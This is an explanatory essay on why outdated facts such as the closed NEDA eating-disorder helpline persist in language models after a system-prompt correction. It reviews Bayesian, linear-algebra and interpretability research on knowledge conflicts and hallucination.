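# Why wrong or outdated information stays in a language model after a system-prompt correction, and how this relates to hallucination

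## What a system-prompt correction changes and what it leaves alone

A large language model generates text from patterns it learned by training on a very large body of writing. Some of that writing was wrong, and some has since become outdated. A chatbot's developer can respond by adding a correction to the system prompt, a block of text placed before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chatbots and is the only major AI lab to do so, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). In the 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a passage on eating-disorder support has Claude direct people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the NEDA helpline, "because NEDA has been permanently disconnected".

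The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) is an American non-profit. It still exists, but it closed its helpline in May 2023. The helpline had run for more than twenty years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

Two decades of referrals to the NEDA helpline left a lot of text on the web. An undated directory entry, the Steinberg Institute's *National Eating Disorders Association Hotline*, still lists the old number, and a resource page headed *text "NEDA" to 741741* still gives the opening hours. UNC's newer *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)* states that the helpline has closed and refers readers to the Alliance. Press coverage from mid-2023 gives a third version, describing NEDA's plan to replace the helpline with a chatbot named Tessa, whose web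 page had gone offline by the time WHYY ran the story. Training data drawn from the web probably includes all three versions, with the oldest by far the most common.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* puts the end of that model's training data in May 2026, three years after the helpline closed. This rules out the simplest explanation for the correction, that training ended before the closure. The correction is absent from the January version of Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) but appears in the 5 February version of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), and Anthropic was still supplying it to both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 in November. The prompt gives no reason for it beyond the disconnection, so Opus 5 may be able to name the right helpline unaided, with the sentence kept as a precaution. More likely, old text about NEDA outweighs new text, and someone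 at Anthropic noticed the effect on the model's answers.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before producing each token, it reads its context, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the word "Alliance" in a system prompt can affect a reply thousands of words later. Feed-forward layers transform each position separately, and researchers have traced much of a model's factual recall to them. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and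 repeats the calculation for the next.

The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that govern each step of this calculation. A model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge, as Augenstein (2026) does in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. No single weight holds what the model knows about the NEDA helpline, and it is not settled where in the network such facts are stored. Augenstein describes experiments in which removing most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers under study barely changed the model's predictions, and suspects that the attention weights store some of this knowledge.

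Developers seldom update a model's weights after release, because further training is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages the model's existing knowledge or abilities. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that companies therefore release a model with a knowledge cutoff, a date after which events are absent or rare in its training data, and keep that cutoff until the next release. The cutoff is less precise than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5: the training data ran to July 2025, but the model's knowledge was most reliable only up to January 2025. Users can't settle on a date by asking the model either. *LLMLagBench* notes that a model can state a cutoff earlier than its real one and still invent events from long after its training ended.

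A system-prompt correction adds text to the model's context. Given a user's question *q*, a model with weights θ computes *p*(answer | *q*; θ), the probability of each possible answer. With a correction *c* in the system prompt, it computes *p*(answer | *c*, *q*; θ). Because θ is the same in both expressions, removing *c* restores the original probabilities exactly.

Reading a prompt does not change a model's weights, so Anthropic has to supply the helpline sentence again at the start of every conversation, no matter how many times Claude has read it before. An older version of the prompt had Claude tell dissatisfied users that it ["cannot retain or learn from the current conversation"]. A company can train a later model on transcripts of conversations, but that is a separate step that produces new weights.

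Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to the prompt apply to Anthropic's website and apps but not to the API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. A counselling service that builds on the API gets the same weights but no helpline sentence, unless it writes one. Anthropic's testers also leave out the system prompt when they study how Claude responds to messages about suicide and self-harm, to see what Anthropic calls "the model's underlying tendencies".

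### Removal, suppression and override

Researchers call a contradiction between the context and a model's stored knowledge a knowledge conflict. A common way to compare the two answers is by log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, measured in nats. Zero means the answers are equally likely. If the Alliance has a probability of 0.9 and NEDA 0.1, the log-odds in favour of the Alliance are ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The corrected answer is then nine times as likely as the outdated one, but a chatbot that draws its words at random according to these probabilities would still name NEDA in one reply out of ten.

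A correction of this kind overrides the old fact, which means that the model answers with the version in its context, whatever its weights still hold. Suppression means that the old association is still stored but stays out of the answer under some conditions. An instruction never to mention NEDA would suppress the association without overriding it, because it gives no replacement. Anthropic's sentence is meant to do both, since it supplies the Alliance and rules out NEDA. Removal, the strongest claim, means that no test that anyone has tried can recover the association from the weights.

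Much of this vocabulary comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field uses the term "machine unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve it for cases where the updated model is statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model trained from scratch on the same data without a precisely specified part that it should forget. A prompt does not meet that standard, and Yoon and colleagues class prompt-side methods as external filters on a system that retains all its learned information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, also separates techniques intended to remove knowledge from those intended to suppress it, and observes that suppression can act on the input, the internal states or the output probabilities without changing the weights.

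The retraining standard is exact, but checking it requires a second training run. It also works less well for facts than for datasets, because nobody could list every page that mentions, for example, the NEDA helpline. Removal in the working sense used here is always provisional, because a better test may later find what current tests missed.

A developer also probably wouldn't want to remove the model's knowledge of NEDA in this case. Someone may tell Claude that they used to call NEDA's helpline and ask what happened to it. A useful reply depends on stored knowledge of the old helpline, and users may still benefit from hearing about NEDA's screening questionnaire and support groups, which it continues to offer. The model needs to stop recommending the closed helpline, and a prompt can in principle achieve that while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact.

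### Stored, active, expressed

"The old fact is still there" can mean that the fact is stored (present in the weights), active (contributing to the computation behind a particular reply) or expressed (present in the reply itself). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades unlearning methods in a similar way, from suppressing behaviour, to weakening the model's internal representations, to true forgetting, which it describes as an open challenge for large models.

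When a user asks Claude to tidy a spreadsheet, what the weights store about NEDA need not affect the reply, so the fact is stored but, for practical purposes, inactive. When a user asks where to find help with bulimia, Claude names the Alliance, as instructed. The question may still have activated the old association inside the model before the correction overrode it. In that case the fact was active but unexpressed, and a reader can't tell this from the reply. If the reply gives NEDA's name, or puts the Alliance's name next to NEDA's opening hours, the fact was both active and expressed.

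*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) presents evidence that a model can represent a concept internally while keeping it out of its text. The researchers instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to avoid a given concept and discarded every reply that mentioned it. They then used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, to detect the concept in those states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored higher under the prohibition than on matched prompts that never raised the concept. Measured at the last token, the gap peaked at 0.28 in the third layer and then shrank in deeper layers. Averaged over all positions in the text, it peaked at 0.63 and persisted through nearly all layers.

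Some of this is unsurprising, because a prompt that forbids a word usually contains it. Ramnauth and Scassellati checked for that by forbidding a description without using the name, and the scores still rose, though a description also refers to its subject. The result may not carry over to corrections, because telling a model to avoid a topic is different from telling it that a fact has changed. A probe that can read a concept from internal states also does not by itself show that the concept influenced the reply. Even so, the finding makes the helpline sentence look awkward, because it names NEDA. Every conversation on Anthropic's apps, including the one about the spreadsheet, begins with text that mentions the organisation whose helpline Claude is supposed to avoid.

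### Wrong, outdated and hallucinated

Stored knowledge can be wrong or outdated, and the two call for different corrections. Wrong information was never true, and the model learned it from errors in its training data, as would happen if a popular directory had misprinted the helpline's number from the start and other sites had copied it. The correction should simply replace it. Outdated information was true when people wrote it down, so its correction needs a date. The old text remains correct about its own time, and a model asked which helpline NEDA ran in 2019 should still draw on it. Augenstein's group similarly distinguishes static facts, temporal facts that change over time, and disputable facts that vary with viewpoint. It also separates conflict between context and memory from conflict within memory, where the training data contained contradictory versions. The helpline case appears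 to involve both kinds of conflict.

A model can give an outdated answer even when the facts changed before its knowledge cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with dated records of who held which post and who owned which company. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's cutoff in September 2022, so it had no way to learn of his successor. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the same model named Toshiba, although Sharp had taken ownership well before the cutoff. If Claude recommended NEDA today, it would be making the second kind of error, which a later cutoff alone might not fix.

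The old helpline also shows that outdated information isn't always harmful. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders announced in *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) that it had acquired NEDA's former number and that calls would redirect to its own line. As long as that arrangement holds, a user who gets the old number from a chatbot still reaches the right people, though only by luck.

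A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The clearest cases are inventions, as when Llama-2 named a coach for the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva who matched nobody in the club's recorded history. Researchers disagree over whether a stale answer, which was once true but is presented as still true, also counts as a hallucination. Both kinds of answer can sound equally confident. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models and found that standard detectors based on uncertainty or truthfulness performed near chance at identifying facts that had changed since the training cutoff. How much leftover knowledge contributes to hallucination after a correction is an empirical question. The model might repeat the old fact unchanged, combine it with the correction into a claim that was never true, or retain it in its weights without harm.

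Different experiments test different senses of persistence. Researchers can test what a model expresses by putting a correction in the prompt, then asking direct questions or setting long tasks that depend on the new fact. A model can score perfectly on these tests while the old fact is still fully active inside it. Probes can detect this activity, and experiments that switch off or replace parts of the computation can show whether it affects the answer. Theory connects the levels by predicting how strong a correction must be, in log-odds, to outweigh an association of a given strength. To check whether the old fact is still stored after a prompt correction, researchers can simply delete the prompt and ask again. Testing storage is harder when developers have changed the weights themselves through unlearning, knowledge editing (a targeted change meant to replace one fact) or synthetic document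 finetuning (further training on many generated documents that all assume a chosen fact). Other researchers then try to recover the original fact. Studies of hallucination and the public record of deployed chatbots mostly concern expressed errors, since people outside the companies can read a commercial model's replies but not its weights.

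## What theory predicts when a prompt contradicts a stored fact

One theory treats a prompt as evidence that the model weighs against what it learned in training, and estimates how often the model should still give the old answer. A second, based on linear algebra, shows that reading a prompt has the same effect on a layer's output as a temporary change to that layer's weights. Both come from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training, so applying them to corrections takes some extrapolation.

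### The prompt as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every training document has a hidden "concept" behind it, such as the format of a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and a prompt sets off the same inference. After two sentences giving the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the sentences fit documents that go from names to nationalities. The prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

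p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As more examples are added to the prompt, each wrong concept loses weight relative to the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the right concept eventually determines the answer.

For a correction, the competing concepts are text in which the old answer holds and text in which the new one does. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

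log-odds after the correction = log-odds before it + ln [p(correction | new) / p(correction | old)]

The last term is the strength of the correction in nats. A strength of 7 nats means the correction is about 1,100 times as likely to appear in text where the Alliance runs the helpline as in text where NEDA does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favours NEDA over the Alliance by 99 to 1 after training. The log-odds in favour of the Alliance then start at −4.6 nats. A correction that adds 7 nats raises them to +2.4, which leaves NEDA with a probability of about 8%. If the correction adds only 5 nats, the log-odds reach +0.4 and NEDA's probability is still about 40%.

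| Strength of the correction | Old answer left, if training favoured it 99 to 1 | Chance that it appears at least once in ten replies | Old answer left, if training favoured it 999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 40% | 99% | 87% |
| 7 nats | 8% | 58% | 48% |
| 9 nats | 1.2% | 11% | 11% |

The last column stands for a fact that training text repeats more often. Going from 99 to 1 to 999 to 1 means the correction must supply 2.3 more nats, and a correction that usually worked now works only about half the time. Counts in the training data don't translate directly into odds, but the direction seems right. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) found that on some questions context swayed models less about real entities than about made-up ones.

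A tester can easily miss a remainder of this size. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), it names the Alliance every time in the 99-to-1 case, even when NEDA still holds 40%. *Leak@k* (2025) raises the same problem for unlearning, where most evaluations rely on greedy decoding. It also illustrates how the probabilities of the remaining tokens rise sharply once a model has sampled the first token of a supposedly forgotten answer. A stale answer with an 8% chance of starting would probably come out fluent and complete, so a reader couldn't tell from its wording that it was the unlikely one.

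Seven nats is a lot of evidence for one sentence to provide. If the model treats the correction as a report from a source that is right 95% of the time and otherwise names the wrong organisation, the report provides ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats, and NEDA's probability is still about 84%. To provide 7 nats, the source would have to be right about 999 times in 1,000. If the model instead treats the correction as an instruction to take the new answer as given, a Bayesian reasoner would assign the old answer zero probability. A sentence in a system prompt could plausibly be a report or an instruction, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which.

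Evidence also can't raise the probability of an answer that starts at exactly zero. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) worked out when a prompt can make a Bayesian predictor optimal for a chosen task. Such a prompt exists if the target is a single task that training covered, but may not exist if the target is substantially new or a mixture of tasks. In their experiments with small networks trained on coins of every bias, a tuned prompt could adapt the networks to one coin with a bias of 0.2. It could not fully adapt them to an even mix of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, although changing the weights could.

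A correction normally requires one definite answer, so the limit on mixtures rarely matters here. A name that first appeared after the knowledge cutoff should be easier to handle than it seems, because the prompt supplies the name and training text contains many documents that state something and stay consistent with it.

### How far real models follow Bayes' rule

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether log-odds really add up. They filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in the character of, for example, a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Their formula is

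log-odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *b* is the starting log-odds, *N* is the number of examples, and γ and α are fitted constants. A further term covers activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states and shifts the log-odds by a constant. The full formula predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

Each example adds less than the one before it. The number needed to reach even odds is (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)), so if α were 0.5, doubling the strength of the starting belief would quadruple the examples required. If corrections behave like persona examples, a developer who repeats a correction to override an outdated fact would get diminishing returns. That is uncertain, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their constants to averages from small models choosing between two options.

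Their fit treats the strength of the evidence as a free parameter. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured it separately in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. In one test item, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and the model has to predict whether the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They used the model's own probabilities to calculate how much more likely an Austen reader is to make that remark than a Shakespeare reader. They then compared the shift in log-odds that Bayes' rule requires with the shift that occurred.

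Every model moved too little on average. The log-odds in the ten tabulated models shifted by only 0.30 to 0.48 nats for each nat required. At 0.48, a model in the invented example would shift by 3.4 of the required 7 nats and still answer NEDA 77% of the time. Larger models followed the rule more consistently, but the largest had about 14 billion weights, and none had the instruction training that chat models receive.

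Models can also give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that when advice contradicted a model's earlier answer and the model could no longer see that answer, its confidence shifted 2.58 times as far as an ideal Bayesian observer's would have. Models gave supporting advice close to the right weight. A system-prompt correction also contradicts the model, so the same overreaction may help it take hold.

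*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concludes that it is not. The paper tests for the martingale property: a Bayesian reasoner can't learn from data it has made up, so generating more observations should leave its predictions unchanged on average. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, where their predictions held steady over short runs of self-generated data but drifted over longer ones. After a correction, a model's own long reply might therefore shift the odds between the old and new answers, even though it adds no new information.

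In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that models fail such exact tests, partly because reordering the same evidence changes their predictions. They measure how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 coin flips, the lightly smoothed predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction worse than the exact Bayesian answer.

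A model can predict well and still give its earlier evidence too much or too little weight. A 50% forecast of heads may rest on two tosses or forty, and the difference shows only in how far new tosses move the forecast. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 tosses as either a list or a count. They then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. By Bayes' rule, the original tosses should weigh as much as 64 new ones in either format. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses and the count the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models first wrote out the totals in a reasoning step, the weights for both formats were between 58 and 67.

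Li and colleagues also compared reporting a probability to a model with instructing it to assume one. No model revised the instructed figure after new tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, but four did when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. A correction therefore has no fixed strength in nats, and the 8% in the invented example would hold only for one wording of the correction and one wording of the question.

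### Reading as a temporary change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a transformer block, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. When the model reads a question, the attention layer's output at a given token is *a* without the correction and *a* + *d* with it. The feed-forward layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, which gives *W*(*a* + *d*) when the correction is present.

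Now leave the correction out and look for a matrix *D* that, added to *W*, gives the same result from *a* alone:

(*W* + *D*)*a* = *W*(*a* + *d*)

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves *Da* = *Wd*. One solution is

*D* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

where *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row and |*a*|² is the sum of its squared entries. To check, multiply *D* by *a*. The product *a*ᵀ*a* equals |*a*|², which cancels the denominator and leaves *Wd*. The rest of the feed-forward layer then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one changes *W* the least, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

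In a two-dimensional example, *W* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), *a* = (1, 2) and *d* = (3, −1). With the correction, the attention output is *a* + *d* = (4, 1), which *W* turns into (8, 5). Without it, the attention output is *a*, which *W* turns into (2, 3). Since *Wd* = (6, 2) and |*a*|² = 5, *D* has rows (1.2, 2.4) and (0.4, 0.8). *W* + *D* then has rows (3.2, 2.4) and (1.4, 1.8), and multiplying it by *a* gives (3.2 + 4.8, 1.4 + 3.6) = (8, 5).

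The same *D* fails at other tokens. Suppose the attention output at the next token is (2, 1) and the correction again adds (3, −1). The layer needs an extra (6, 2), but *D* supplies (4.8, 1.6). If the attention output is instead (2, −1), which is at right angles to *a*, *D* supplies nothing.

Real transformers also carry each block's input forward past its layers, so the layer's output needs a second patch. With both patches, Dherin and colleagues matched the outputs of a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to all token positions and to later blocks.

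Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) covered the designs behind current open models such as Gemma and Llama in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They prompted Gemma 3 to write a Martian weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then ran a copy without the prompt, using patches to its weights that were recalculated for every token. At 32-bit precision, the copy chose the same words as the original.

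None of this removes the stored fact, because the computer running the model never calculates *D*. *D* also differs from token to token, as *a* does, and becomes zero when the correction leaves the context, as *d* does. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025) looked for a single patch for all tokens and obtained a least-squares compromise across examples. Writing such a patch into the stored weights would be a form of knowledge editing, but it would only approximate the prompt's effect.

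Expanding *W*(*a* + *d*) into *Wa* + *Wd*, the uncorrected result plus a correction, doesn't show that the old fact remains active, either. The term *d* is the corrected output minus *a*, so it may cancel some or all of *a*.

### What the equations can't settle

The weight-change result holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, provided the vector *a* is not zero. Some designs must meet further conditions, such as having an adjustable scale after the last normalisation step. The result can't predict whether a model will follow a correction, because the equation holds exactly in both cases. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this procedure as a learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, the method behind ordinary training, but concede that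 any series of additive changes can be written this way.

Xie and colleagues' proof relies on much stronger assumptions. Documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators, and the network must reproduce the training distribution exactly. The right concept must also belong to the family that training covered and, for the main result, differ enough from the others. Web text is messier than text from such a mixture, and chat models go through further training that changes their starting odds in ways that counting documents would not reveal.

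If researchers define a correction's strength as the change in log-odds from before the correction to after it, the formula holds by definition. It makes a testable prediction only if they measure the strength separately, as in Imran and colleagues' comparison, or fit it to other cases, as in Bigelow and colleagues' work.

Neither account can show whether the old fact was active. Two models might each name NEDA 8% of the time after the same correction, one because the old association rarely activates and the other because it always activates but the correction usually outweighs it. Their log-odds would be identical, and each would have a *D* that reproduces its outputs exactly.

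## What happens inside the model when a correction is read

Researchers have to examine a model's internal calculations to find out whether an old fact was active while the model produced a corrected answer. They can do this with open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### One answer through the layers

In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick introduced a test that later researchers have reused. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model learned Warsaw in training, so its next word shows whether it used the prompt or its training.

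As the model processes the prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's state. Each attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to this state rather than overwriting it, so the state after the last layer is the sum of the token's initial state and every layer's output.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) summarises how recall works when nothing in the prompt contradicts it, based on an account from Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023). At the word "Poland", early and middle feed-forward layers add information about the country. At the end of the prompt, where the answer must appear, attention heads extract the part needed to answer the question, and Warsaw becomes likely. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), credits earlier research with the idea that feed-forward layers work as key-value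 memories, in which a pattern in the model's internal state (the key) triggers stored content (the value). When the prompt also mentions London, other attention heads copy London forward from the first sentence.

After the last layer, the model gives every word *w* a score, *z*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · *h*, where *h* is the final state and *u*(*w*) is a fixed list of numbers for that word. Each probability is *e* raised to the word's score, divided by the total for all words. In a ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

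ln [*p*(London) / *p*(Warsaw)] = *z*(London) − *z*(Warsaw) = [*u*(London) − *u*(Warsaw)] · *h*

Because *h* is a sum, the log-odds are also a sum, with one term for each attention head and feed-forward layer. The model rescales *h* just before this step, but researchers treat the scale as fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall contributes 6 nats towards Warsaw and copying contributes 8 nats towards London. The log-odds then favour London by 2 nats, and if these are the only two candidates, Warsaw still has a probability of about 12%. The Bayesian account also added a starting belief to the strength of the evidence, but here researchers can measure the terms inside the model.

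Early studies tried to sort attention heads by whether they promote stored information or information from the prompt. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that "memory heads" promote the stored answer and "context heads" promote the prompt's answer, and that removing one group shifts answers towards the other source. Ortu and colleagues described a similar competition the same year. The simplest interpretation of this work is that the stored fact is active in every reply and a successful correction only outweighs it.

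### How a correction can weaken recall

Paraselli and colleagues found that the two sources are not independent. They used models that accept images as well as text, so they could present the same landmark by name or as a photograph. They first gave the model a sentence of context containing a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked the question, much as a user's question follows a system prompt. They kept only items that the model answered correctly when nothing contradicted the true answer.

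When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer for 2% of the named buildings and 83% of the pictured ones. The gap varied widely between models. Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap on this question, and Ministral-3-8B gave the stored answer 89% of the time even for named buildings.

Paraselli and colleagues blocked the positions of the landmark's name from attending to the false sentence, and the stored answer became much more likely. The block could have stopped those positions from carrying the false answer forward, or it could have stopped the false sentence from weakening recall in the feed-forward layers. To test this, they kept the block but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. Most of the shift disappeared, which supports the second explanation, that the feed-forward layers retrieve less of the stored fact once the model has linked the name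 to the contradicting sentence.

Photographs seem to avoid this effect because the model needs more layers to recognise what they show, and by then the recall layers have already run. When Paraselli and colleagues copied the photograph's late-layer states back into the first layer, which in effect let the model recognise it earlier, the rate of stored answers fell towards the rate for names.

A correction may therefore keep an old fact from becoming fully active, which is a stronger effect than outweighing it at the end. This depends on an early match between the correction and the question. When the context sentence referred to a landmark by picture and the question used its name, stored answers became more common in all three models tested this way. If the same holds for wording, a correction that mentions "NEDA" would work less well for a user who describes the helpline without naming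 it. Paraselli and colleagues didn't test that. Their causal experiments covered only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and mainly the types of fact that had shown the largest gaps.

### Heads that change roles

The division into memory heads and context heads has also held up poorly. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) examined a small 26-layer Gemma model using questions about capital cities. They set the output of one component at a time to zero and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. The prompts contained either no contradiction, a single false sentence, or a fluent paragraph of invented evidence for the false answer.

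Few components behaved the same way in all three settings. Removing a layer made the stored answer more likely in every setting for only 6 of the 26 attention layers and 1 of the 26 feed-forward layers. Individual heads could even reverse their roles. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the likelihood of the prompt's answer when the contradiction was one sentence long, which is the effect expected from removing a memory head.

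| Head removed | Change in prompt's answer, one false sentence | Change in prompt's answer, false paragraph | Change in stored answer, one false sentence | Change in stored answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

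The last two heads supported the stored answer when the prompt contradicted it in one sentence, but supported the prompt's answer when the contradiction was a paragraph long. A head's output depends on the state it receives, and a longer contradiction changes that state.

For the same reason, intervening on more heads doesn't always help more. With the false paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the single most effective head raised it to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong propose JUICE, a method that uses only heads whose effect is consistent across types of contradiction. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of them added. They report that it generally outperformed earlier methods across 11 datasets and six models.

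Their comparisons also show that a model can still have access to a stored fact when a prompt overrides it. In one set of results, a false paragraph cut correct answers about capitals from 94.1% to 1.1%. Removing heads with a version of Jin and colleagues' method brought accuracy back to 88.1%, while instructing the model to answer from memory brought it to 35.7%. However, removing heads also lowered accuracy to 84.3% when there was no contradiction, and the same method recovered no answers about book authors.

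Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' capitals test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Yu's group had found that models rely more on stored answers for countries that appear often in their training data. That pattern held in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. The wording of the question often mattered more. With the false capital stated in the same way, Qwen3-14B never favoured the stored capital with a question-and-answer prompt, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. "Of course" adds no evidence about the capital, so the stored answer must have remained available even when the model didn't give it.

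To see at which layer a model settles on an answer, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the state at an earlier layer. In every model family, the scores for the prompt's answer and the stored answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This is compatible with suppression in early layers, because Fouilhé and colleagues took their readings at the last position in the prompt, while Paraselli and colleagues intervened at the position of the name. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictions within stored knowledge, cautions that the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers.

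### Directions that the logit lens misses

The logit lens is based on word scores, so it also can't detect directions in a model's state that have almost no effect on the score of any word. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studies this "dark space", defined as the 5% of directions with the weakest effect on the scores, or 205 directions in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

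The researchers shuffled the dark part of the state between token positions in layers 20 to 23 and left the rest unchanged. In some tests they gave the model a passage that contradicted a well-known fact, and in others they asked it factual questions with no passage. As a control, they shuffled a different set of directions, chosen to reduce the model's general ability to predict text by the same amount.

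On one set of passages that contradicted its stored answers, Qwen3-8B normally favoured the passage's answer 88% of the time. The dark shuffle cut this to 22%, while the control cut it only to 81%. On questions about cities asked without a passage, the dark shuffle lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%, but the control lowered it to 83%. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dark shuffle reduced use of the passage from 83% to 65% and left recall unchanged. Strengthening the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, though in Llama this gain faded when the change was large.

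So a model can fail to follow its context while its recall stays intact. Kuleshova and colleagues also tracked a plausible answer that was in neither the passage nor the model's stored knowledge, and its probability rose almost exactly in step with that of the stored answer. A model that fails to use a correction could therefore produce another likely-sounding name instead of the outdated one.

### Reading the conflict from internal states

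Software libraries are a common source of outdated knowledge because functions change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Python tasks to three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and noted which functions and operators each model used. They then repeated the task, adding a statement that Python had removed one of these or had replaced a function with a renamed copy. They invented the changes, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

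A probe was trained on the model's internal state at the first token of the reply to predict whether the code would follow what the model had learned in training or the prompt. Its accuracy rose towards the later layers when it was trained and tested on the same kind of task. A probe trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested on code was about 50% accurate overall, no better than guessing. Its accuracy reached 80.65% in the best layer of the largest model, but choosing the best of many layers inflates that figure.

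Bae and colleagues next tried to steer the models by shifting their states along the probe's direction. In the 8-billion-parameter model, steering with the probe trained on questions could switch 25% of eligible code answers to the stored version, but only 9% to the prompt's version. For capitals, steering with a probe trained on capital questions could switch 20% and 1%, respectively. It seems difficult to make a model rely more on a correction this way when the stored fact is as familiar as a capital city.

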